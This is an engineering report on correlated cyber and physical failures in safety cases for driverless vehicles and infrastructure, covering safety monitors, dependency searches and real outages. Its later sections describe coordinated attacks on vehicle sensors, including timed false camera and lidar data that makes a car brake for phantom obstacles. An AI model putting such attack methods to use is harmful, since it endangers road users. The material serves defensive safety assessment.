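# Correlated cyber and physical failures in safety cases for autonomous systems

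## What a safety case claims, and why joint failures threaten it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military systems need one, and developers of driverless vehicles and drones now write them too. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems, but that autonomy adds a difficulty because there may be no human present to manage a failure.

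The backup for an autonomous system has to be another machine, so safety cases tend to multiply the two machines' failure probabilities. If each machine rarely fails, both should fail at once far more rarely. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A storm, a power fault or an attacker can hit both machines at once, and the real risk may then be a hundred times the calculated risk.

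### A driverless taxi and its monitor

A driverless taxi might have a main driving system that runs neural networks on camera images and controls the steering, acceleration and braking. A second, simpler device, called a safety monitor, checks the main system's actions and overrides dangerous ones. In this taxi, the monitor scans the road with a laser sensor (lidar) and brakes if the taxi comes too close to something ahead. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car of much the same design in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, and real robotaxis have similar safeguards. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have backup collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop the car when the primary system does not respond, along with a second braking system and separate power sources.

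*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "hazard" to mean a situation that could give rise to harm. For the taxi, one hazard is closing on an obstacle too fast. The safety function is the action that prevents the harm, here emergency braking. A demand is a situation in which the vehicle must perform that function, such as when a child steps off the kerb or a lorry sheds its load. A channel is a route by which the vehicle performs the function, or by which something defeats it. The driving system is one channel for braking and the monitor is another. Each contains cyber channels, which run through software, data and networks, and physical channels, which run through hardware, power, sensors and the surroundings.

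Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same function. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the company's onboard computing to two independent engines, which share the work until one fails and the other takes over. Diversity means that the channels differ in design. Two identical computers running the same program protect the taxi if a chip in one burns out, but a bug in the program will affect both. The taxi's monitor is diverse as well as redundant, because it has a different sensor and, like the monitor in the simulation, uses no machine learning.

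### From claim to evidence

*Security informed safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts something about the system. Evidence, such as test results, design documents or field experience, supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that links the two. A claim without justification is an assumption. A simplified case for the taxi, with invented figures, might run as follows.

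- Claim: on the streets it serves, the taxi fails to brake for an obstacle on at most 1 demand in 1,000,000.
  - Sub-claim 1: the driving system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Evidence: road tests and simulated obstacles.
  - Sub-claim 2: the monitor fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. Evidence: track tests of the monitor by itself.
  - Sub-claim 3: the two fail independently. Evidence: design documents that show separate sensors, computers and power supplies.
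- Argument: the taxi fails to brake only if both channels fail on the same demand, so the two figures multiply.

Sub-claims 1 and 2 have tests behind them. Sub-claim 3 has drawings.

Real cases are much longer. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary case for airport surface surveillance that fills 200 pages, and reports that industry typically writes its cases as free text. Researchers favour diagrams such as Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a top goal into subgoals and evidence. A diagram would at least show sub-claim 3 separately. But as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out, the notation shows how the parts of an argument connect and offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. The reviewer makes that judgement by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons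 why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

### The assumption that carries the number

Let A be the driving system's failure on a given demand and B the monitor's failure on the same demand. The two are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two independent failures each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of both is 1 in 1,000,000. A tester can support the 1 in 1,000 figure with a few thousand demands, but demonstrating 1 in 1,000,000 directly would take millions. The assumption of independence supplies the remaining factor of a thousand without any testing.

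In every case, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the chance that the monitor fails on a demand that the driving system has also failed. If the failures are independent, this chance is still 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that both channels work perfectly in clear weather, that 1 demand in 100 comes in dense fog, and that each channel fails one time in ten in fog. Each channel's overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, so sub-claims 1 and 2 remain true. But every failure of the driving system happens in fog, where the monitor fails one time in ten. Both therefore fail on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case.

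Some papers on driverless cars calculate the probability of a joint failure by multiplying the failure probabilities of the individual subsystems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) assumes that two sensing subsystems fail independently, each with probability p, so both fail with probability p squared. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives a similar product for redundant neural networks, then drops the independence assumption because it may not hold. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes only approximate independence between sensing subsystems, which it justifies by counting missed dangers and phantom dangers separately. The error from assuming independence is exactly the covariance of the two failures, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses this to show that the assumption overstates the reliability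 of a redundant design whenever its components tend to fail together.

The word "independent" is part of the trouble. A backup system is often called independent because it has its own parts, whereas statistical independence concerns which demands make which channel fail. Separate parts are evidence of statistical independence, sometimes good evidence, but fog can make both channels fail even if they have separate power supplies. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a fully independent channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking as typically neither economically feasible nor desirable. It asks developers either to verify independence or to include the dependence in their statistical models.

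Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor can become less effective as the driver improves, a further problem that arises even when a developer measures the right quantity. They ran five versions of a neural-network driver, taken from successive stages of training, through 2,400 simulated scenarios each, with and without the same monitor. They recorded the monitor's coverage, the share of the driver's would-be crashes that the monitor prevented. In default traffic without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29, but the monitor's coverage fell from 76% for the second to 57% for the fifth. The better driver had learned to handle many of the easier hazards, so a larger share of those that remained were ones the monitor could not handle. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less than the second without the monitor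 but 18% more with it.

A developer who applied the old coverage figure to the new driver would have underestimated the accident rate by 39%, averaged over the traffic conditions. Terrosi and colleagues call the approach of multiplying separately measured figures for the driver and monitor "illusory". Their simulated car was deliberately immature and crashed very often, so the percentages do not apply to a real fleet. The driver and monitor still need to be tested together after every retraining, because nobody can assume that the effect is rare.

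### Four ways for both channels to fail

Failures are correlated when the probability that they occur together is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Engineers have four overlapping terms for how failures come to coincide, and people often confuse them.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One event or condition makes two or more channels fail | Dense fog blinds both the cameras and the lidar |
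| Common mode | Channels fail in the same way, whether or not for the same reason | Both report a clear road with a pedestrian on it, one because of a gap in its training data, the other because of a loose cable |
| Cascade | One failure causes the next | The driving system's faulty computer floods the vehicle's network, and the monitor's braking command arrives too late |
| Coordinated attack | Somebody deliberately attacks several channels, or one channel at a moment chosen to fit a physical event | False data sets off the emergency brake in the middle of a junction |

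Published definitions of common cause and common mode failures differ. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes that common cause failures can also be common mode failures, and that the potential for common cause failures reduces the effectiveness of redundancy. The ISO wording in the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, adds that the failures must not be consequences of each other, which rules out a cascade. For common mode failures, Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) follows the International Atomic Energy Agency and requires a single cause, whereas the ISO text in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* allows different causes. The ISO definition is more useful to a reviewer because it separates the manner of failure from its cause.

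Different kinds of joint failure need different remedies. Diverse software helps against a shared bug. Isolating the two computers from each other helps against a cascade but not against fog. McDermid, Jia and Habli give the classic example of a cascade from aviation, where a burst engine can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines as well as removing thrust. Some common causes lie downstream of both channels, so a reviewer who compares only sensors and computers will miss them. For example, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), on architectures in which a verified safety layer overrides a learned one, assumes that the brakes work. If they malfunction, the vehicle may fail to slow even though the safety layer issued the correct override.

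Attacks have no natural frequency because an attacker chooses when to act. Fog is present on 1 demand in 100, but an attacker can wait for it. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of someone who could alter a vehicle's data and might apply its emergency brake "at opportune moments", such as in the centre of a junction, where stopping could be hazardous. The harm comes from the timing, since the brake itself works correctly.

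The attack on the Ukrainian power grid on 23 December 2015 was the other kind of coordinated attack, on several channels at once. In Netkachova and Bloomfield's account, intruders disconnected 30 substations and cut power to 80,000 customers, and the operation also included a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the phone systems unavailable to their users. Multiplying the probability of a blackout by the probability of a telephone failure would not have given a valid estimate of the risk of both, because that calculation assumes the failures are independent and here one operation targeted both systems.

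### Why safety and security grew apart

One profession has dealt with accidents and another with attacks. Safety engineering dates from around 1950, when spaceflight and some military projects created new risks, and its early methods dealt with things that break. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment.

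In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) describe safety engineers as valuing openness and assuming random, unintentional failures and a benevolent operator. Safety engineers rate a risk by its severity and likelihood. Security engineers assume an intelligent opponent who adapts, which makes likelihood much harder to estimate. They also give great weight to motive and treat secrecy as a legitimate defence. A transparent safety case can show an attacker where the system is weak. Safety and security can also conflict in a system's design. Many trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which is good safety practice but, according to Netkachova and Bloomfield, makes denial-of-service attacks relatively easy.

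*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) proposes bringing security into the safety case itself, under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The analyst sets out the existing case as claims, arguments and evidence, then asks how an attack might affect each claim. The analyst then looks for security controls that could support the claim, checks how those controls affect the design, and repeats the process. The hazards stay the same, but the analyst has to reconsider how likely each one is to end in an accident, because the case can no longer assume that nobody intends harm.

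Bloomfield and colleagues tried this on the skeleton of a case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, and found that a significant portion of it needed explicit attention to security. The claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluator tested can be tricky to support even without an attacker, and security made it particularly significant. The claim that the device will go on working had to cover malicious events and attackers whose abilities improve over its lifetime. The evidence was also open to doubt, since someone might corrupt a testing tool so that it hides its findings. They also warned that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers, which is sub-claim 3 in the taxi's safety case. The taxi's drawings show separate computers but would not show that both accept updates from the same server.

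The 2013 work was an outline, and how far to merge safety and security remains in dispute. Johnson and Kelly consider a single unified process unrealistic, partly because several major security patches can arrive before one joint analysis is finished. They prefer separate safety and security work with fixed points for exchanging information. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which concerns a Chinese word that covers both ideas, reads the slogan narrowly, to mean that a security problem may defeat a safety argument without itself being a safety problem. This reading is useful to a reviewer because it treats a security weakness as a potential defeater of a particular claim.

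*Security-informed safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes a safety case that ignores security as incomplete and unconvincing. NPSA also publishes a suite of guidance on security-informed safety. Guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument was scarcer. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) notes this gap and aims to fill it with a framework based on Johnson and Kelly's approach.

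### Two meanings of escalation

Engineers and governments mean different things by escalation. For an engineer, a system escalates when it passes a problem on, for example to another device or a human operator. The response threshold is the level of evidence or danger at which the system degrades its service, stops or calls a human. A threshold that is too high makes the taxi react late, while one that is too low makes it brake unnecessarily, which can also cause harm. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a test driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

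For a government, escalation means responding more strongly to an opponent. The conflict threshold is the point at which a state treats hostile acts as grounds for such a response, including armed force. If false data halted a hundred taxis in a hundred junctions, each taxi would cross its response threshold in a fraction of a second, based on its own sensor readings. Ministers might need weeks to decide whether the attack also crossed a conflict threshold, which would depend on how many people it hurt, who was behind it and how sure the government was of the attacker's identity.

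## Finding what the digital and physical channels share

Fog undermines the taxi's safety case because the cameras and the lidar sense through the same air. An analyst can look for such shared dependencies before an accident exposes them. A dependency search systematically looks for anything that two or more channels need. Every shared item is a possible defeater of the claim that those channels fail independently.

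### Running the search

The search has five steps.

1. List every channel that performs the safety function, and every channel that takes over when one of them fails. Include people, such as remote staff and recovery crews.
2. For each channel, write down what it needs in order to work, then what each of those things needs in turn.
3. Sort the needs under six heads: power and communications, location, software and training data, sensors and timing signals, human helpers, and maintenance and updates.
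4. Mark every item that more than one channel needs.
5. For each marked item, ask what happens if it stops, if it is wrong, and if every vehicle needs it at once.

The second step takes the most judgement, because a trace could go on indefinitely. The monitor needs a power supply, the supply needs the battery, the battery needs a charging depot and the depot needs the electricity grid. A trace can stop when it reaches something the channel could do without for as long as the danger lasts. The taxi can brake during a citywide power cut, so the trace for emergency braking ends at the battery. The trace for advice from remote staff has to include the grid, because their messages pass through phone masts that run on grid power. The analyst therefore has to repeat the trace for each safety function.

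This example applies the search to the taxi, using invented details. It adds a third channel, the remote staff who advise the car when its software has low confidence in a decision.

| Head | Driving system | Monitor | Remote staff | Shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and communications | Own power supply, main battery | Own power supply, main battery | Office power, mobile network | Main battery; the grid behind the office and the phone masts |
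| Location | Computer bay in the boot | Same bay | Office in another city | The bay, which could flood or overheat |
| Software and training data | Neural networks trained on fleet recordings | Simple program, no machine learning | Screen with the driving system's labels for objects | The labels, including any wrong ones |
| Sensors and timing signals | Cameras, satellite time | Lidar, satellite time | The car's camera images | Satellite time; the cameras; the air in front of the sensors |
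| Human helpers | Staff who answer its questions | Staff who release the car after an emergency stop | Shift supervisors | One pool of staff for the whole fleet |
| Maintenance and updates | Company update server | Same server | Same server | The server; the technician who calibrates both sensors |

The drawings in the taxi's safety case are accurate, but the driving system and the monitor still share a battery, a computer bay, a clock and an update server.

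A shared item weakens the safety case less if the developer can show that the vehicle stays safe without it. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, takes this approach to its remote staff. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) writes that a missing reply from them should not affect the lorry's safety, whatever the reason. The lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A reviewer would accept that answer for one lorry, but would then ask whether fifty lorries would have room to pull off the same stretch of road at the same time.

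A safety case needs to address wrong advice from remote staff as a separate failure. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Because the car relied on that information, the car and the worker were not two independent checks in this case.

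### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer.

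Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

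Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Staff or first responders had to retrieve it in the rest, at least 63 cases according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Not every stop involved a dark signal, because Waymo's total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion.

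The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A safety case based on performance at individual junctions might have shown a good result. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars all relied on the same group of people to answer their queries, and the blackout caused many cars to send queries at once.

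City records show how the same overload affected emergency dispatchers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another obstructed fire crews heading to the substation fire.

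The hotline was meant to help clear cars that had stopped in the wrong place. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed both the slow advice to cars and the slow hotline to the surge in requests. So the channel for dealing with stalled cars became overloaded for the same reason that the cars had stalled. A dependency search would put both under "human helpers", provided that the analyst had listed the hotline as a channel. SFMTA describes an earlier warning, an emergency on 8 June 2025 when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

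SFMTA says it cannot fully separate the effect of stranded cars from that of the blackout using its records, which it keeps to run emergency services. It also expects that its busy staff recorded fewer incidents than occurred.

In the first days after the blackout, some experts suspected instead that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quoted them and reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing mentions a network failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed three possibilities, which he marked as speculation: the cars had no wireless link, the cars rejected the advice they received, or the staff received more requests than they could handle.

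Waymo's later account fits the last of these explanations, a surge in requests to its staff. If the network had failed completely, the requests could not have reached the staff and Waymo would not have seen a surge. A patchy network could still have delayed some of the answers. Axios names no network operator and gives no measurements, so a reviewer should treat the network failure as possible and the surge as the better-supported cause. The search should include both either way, because traffic signals and phone masts depend on the same grid.

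### Why enough staff on average is too few in a blackout

Remote assistance is cheap because cars usually need help at different times. A simple queueing model shows what happens when many need it at once. The model's numbers have to be invented because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

Suppose that a city has 800 taxis and 10 remote staff, and that each request takes an average of 30 seconds to answer, so the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each taxi asks for help once every 80 minutes, so 10 requests arrive per minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times are exponentially distributed, the standard Erlang C queueing formula gives a chance of only about 4% that a request has to wait. A manager might conclude from these figures that the team is too large.

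Now the signals go dark, and each moving taxi asks once every 16 minutes. At first 50 requests arrive per minute, 30 more than the staff can answer. The queue does not grow at that rate for long, because a taxi that is already waiting does not ask again. If Q is the number of taxis waiting, then

change in Q per minute = (800 − Q) / 16 − 20

The first term is the number of new requests from taxis that are still moving, and the second is the number answered. Starting from an empty queue, the solution after t minutes is approximately

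Q = 480 × (1 − e^(−t/16))

| Minutes since the signals failed | Taxis waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 290 | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 410 | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 470 | 23 minutes |

The queue levels off at 480 taxis, 60% of the fleet. It stops growing only because too few taxis are still moving to produce more than 20 requests a minute. If the power returned after an hour and every taxi resumed its usual rate of requests, the staff would still need about 37 minutes to clear the backlog.

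With 20 staff instead of 10, the queue would still settle at 160 taxis, each waiting about four minutes. Reducing the number of requests works better than hiring. The blackout causes 40 of the 50 requests a minute. If the company could tell every taxi that the signals were out, and this removed nine in ten of those extra requests, 14 a minute would remain and the original 10 staff could cope.

Waymo has chosen much the same remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in these requests sets off an internal alert. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who says that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out" at dark signals. This reduces the load on one shared item but adds another, the blackout notice, which now belongs in the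 dependency table. A reviewer should ask what the fleet would do if the notice failed to arrive or was false.

Real staffing figures are incomplete but suggest that the example is plausible. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles as of February 2026, or one for every 43. Even if all 70 had been serving San Francisco in December, each would have had about 12 cars from the affected area, though not all 829 cars were there at the same moment. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo explains that it decides how many staff it needs by tracking requests by city and time of day, alongside projected trips and mileage. Such forecasts work for a Friday evening rush but will not account for a substation fire unless somebody includes one.

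The reply also says that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. But during the blackout, according to Waymo's filing, cars with a question about a dark signal waited for a person. A blackout can therefore increase both the number of requests and the share that need a human. Scaling up the ordinary workload in proportion to the number of requests would underestimate the workload during a blackout.

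Waymo has remote staff at four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and work moves automatically to another site if one fails. This protects against the loss of a site but adds no spare capacity in a surge, because the sites already draw on a common pool. The simple queue model is also optimistic in assuming that an answer always gets a taxi moving. Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He warns that poor handling of a queue can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

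Tests of a single car cannot show the effect of fleet size. If each car asks for help once every 16 minutes in a blackout, the requests are a much more serious problem in a fleet of 800 than in a fleet of 20. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that operators should meet extra permit conditions above a certain fleet size. SFMTA likewise wants emergency planning duties that grow with the fleet. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address. The queue of help requests supports the city's position, since staffing that passed a review at one fleet size could fail at a larger one without any change to the cars.

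### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu under the name Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, this time without a blackout. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the first calls to the police came at 8:57 pm. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

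*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account of the outage. The taxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. The passenger called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

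The only published cause is the police's phrase, "system failure", and the investigation was still open in early April 2026. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the link between the cars and Baidu's central computers had probably failed, and that a fault in the driving software was less likely. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a fault in cloud communications or a flaw in the algorithms triggered a "safe stop" in each car. The Next Web (2026) described the event as a correlated failure, in which every vehicle fails "for the same reason".

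That last description is probably right, even without a confirmed cause. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening, the company would expect one stalled car. A hundred in one evening points to something the cars had in common. It could have been a network, a server, a software update or something else, and each would call for a different repair. A safety case can cite Wuhan as evidence that a fleet can stop together, but not yet to show which shared item is the most dangerous.

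If Zhu is right, the Wuhan event was worse than San Francisco's in one respect, because the fault that stopped the cars would also have cut them off from the people who were supposed to help them. Two of the table's headings, communications and human helpers, would have failed together, whereas in San Francisco requests still reached the staff and waited. Waymo says that if its cars lose contact, they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Whether a car should do that or stop where it is depends on the danger at each place, but the developer has to test either response with the link cut and many cars affected at once.

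Apollo Go suspended its service throughout the city and then resumed it gradually. According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, China responded by no longer issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, and the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies fell. The halt also applied to companies whose cars had kept moving.

### The Gulf data centres, March 2026

Fleet operators often run their central software in rented data centres, and so do the companies that handle their payments and maps. Cloud providers protect customers against the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. In March 2026, drone attacks tested this arrangement in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain during the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

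Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, recorded the sequence in its public status log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). At about 4:30 pm UAE time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire service shut off power to the site, including its generators. This is an example of how a sensible response to one danger can disable a protection against another, however reliable that protection is.

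At first the design worked. Traffic moved to the other two zones, and the main storage service ran normally. AWS said the event did not affect customers who had spread their applications over several zones. About 17 hours after the first notice, a second UAE zone lost power. Within minutes, AWS also reported trouble in a zone in Bahrain, which belongs to a different region of its network. On 2 March, Pacific time, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain.

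So sites meant to back each other up failed together. AWS had designed its storage service to survive the total loss of one zone. With two zones down, customers saw high failure rates when they tried to store or retrieve data. The third zone kept running its existing machines, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The web console and command-line tools that customers would normally use to move their work elsewhere also broke down, because they depended on the infrastructure that had failed.

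Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes the damage to several sites as simultaneous, but the two UAE zones failed 17 hours apart, which gave customers time to act on the first failure. During those hours AWS recommended both its other UAE zones and other regions as alternatives. Customers who picked the zone that failed next, or Bahrain, moved to another target. A drone strike in a war is strong evidence that other sites may be hit, whereas an ordinary fire in one building is little evidence of a fire in the next. The chance of losing the second zone, given the loss of the first, was therefore far higher than any figure based on years of power faults would have suggested.

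A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In September AWS announced that the damage there had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, and that it could not restore data customers had stored only in Bahrain. It also gave up on recovering data held only in the first UAE zone, and listed all three UAE zones as affected. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) reports that people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or use banking apps.

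In the search, an analyst would file all this under "location", but only if they asked what the distance between sites protects against. A gap of several kilometres protects against a fire or a burst pipe but not a regional blackout, and a drone campaign can affect sites in two countries. A safety case that relies on a backup site should therefore name the events that the distance is meant to protect against. A fleet in the Gulf would have needed a copy of its central software outside the region, and a rehearsal of switching to it without the local console. Most of AWS's Bahrain customers moved out between the March and April strikes, and those who had copies elsewhere could start again from them.

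## Deciding which coordinated attacks to assume

An attacker could use the taxi's dependency table as a list of targets and attack combinations of items that no storm or substation fire would affect together. A safety case cannot cover every combination, so it needs an attacker assumption, which describes the most capable attacker against whom its claims still hold. Without one, nobody can tell whether "at most 1 demand in 1,000,000" includes demands that occur while someone is interfering with the sensors.

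### What the assumption has to specify

An attacker assumption has five parts.

- **Aim:** the harm the attacker wants. To cause a collision, the attacker needs the taxi to miss a real obstacle. To block a street, the attacker needs it to stop for an imaginary one.
- **Access:** what the attacker can reach, such as the company's network, a supplier's network or the pavement beside the car.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the defences, from nothing at all to the full design.
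- **Channels reached:** how many channels the attacker can affect in one operation.
- **Timing:** whether the attacker acts at a random moment, waits for a suitable one, or can make two effects coincide to a fraction of a second.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) gives a worked example for a car that combines camera and lidar data. The attacker wants the car to detect an object that does not exist and brake suddenly. The attacker is near the road with a clear view of the car's sensors, and has no inside knowledge of its software but can estimate how the two sensors are aligned. The false camera image and the false lidar reading must arrive within the same sensor cycle, which lasts tens of milliseconds. These details are specific enough for a reviewer to dispute, unlike a phrase such as "a sophisticated attacker." For example, a reviewer could ask how long anyone could keep two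 effects aligned on a moving car.

### Four forms of coordination

Coordinated attacks differ mainly in how the attacker uses time.

| Form | What the attacker does | Example with the taxi | Timing the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Affects several channels at once | The cameras and the lidar both miss the same pedestrian | Effects that coincide |
| Preparatory | Disables a defence, then acts | The fleet loses contact with its remote staff, then false obstacles stop the cars | The right order, with the defence still down when the main attack comes |
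| Concealing | Hides physical damage behind false or missing data | Somebody damages the brakes while the car's health reports stay normal | Control of the data for as long as the damage must stay hidden |
| Opportunistic | Waits for an event that somebody or something else causes | The hotline for stalled cars goes down during a citywide blackout | Patience, and the ability to act promptly |

One operation can take several of these forms. Opportunistic attacks are easy to overlook because neither the security team nor the safety team considers the combined failure. The security team sees only a brief failure of a telephone line, and the safety team sees only a blackout it has already analysed.

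### Ukraine, 10 October 2022

*Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation by Mandiant, Google's security company, into an attack by Sandworm, a group that Mandiant ties to Russian military intelligence. Sandworm had entered the network of a Ukrainian infrastructure organisation by June 2022, and may have had access to its substation control system for up to three months. On 10 October the group cut the power, probably by opening circuit breakers. At the same time, Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in a number of cities, including the one where the organisation was located. According to SC Media, the outage lasted less than a day.

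It is fairly clear that the intrusion caused the outage, as the investigators concluded, although they could not recover the commands themselves. It is not clear why the outage happened on that date. The attackers may have had their tool ready about three weeks earlier, which suggests that they were waiting for a particular moment, but Proska and colleagues write that they "lack sufficient evidence to assess a possible link" with the missiles. They also noticed that the attackers erased data two days later but missed the control system, where erasing data would have helped to cover their tracks. This may be because different teams within the operation failed to coordinate, which would make it harder to assume that they coordinated with a missile force.

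Later accounts leave out this doubt. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cites the case as an example of hackers coordinating power cuts with missile strikes. *AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) adds that the cyber operations masked the state of the grid, which the Mandiant investigators do not report. A safety case that cites Ukraine should therefore cite the original investigation, which supports the claim that a cyberattack and a missile campaign can hit the same city on the same day. Whether anyone planned the timing affects how often to expect another such overlap, but not the harm to a hospital that lost power that day.

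### Poland, 29 December 2025

It is even harder to tell whether an attacker waited for bad weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacks all came on one day, during a spell of cold and snowstorms. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents, where the attack stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

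The attacks were clearly simultaneous. The evidence that they were also opportunistic is weak, because late December is usually cold in Poland and the New Year holiday would explain the date just as well. CERT Polska notes the weather but does not claim that the attackers timed the attacks for it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group.

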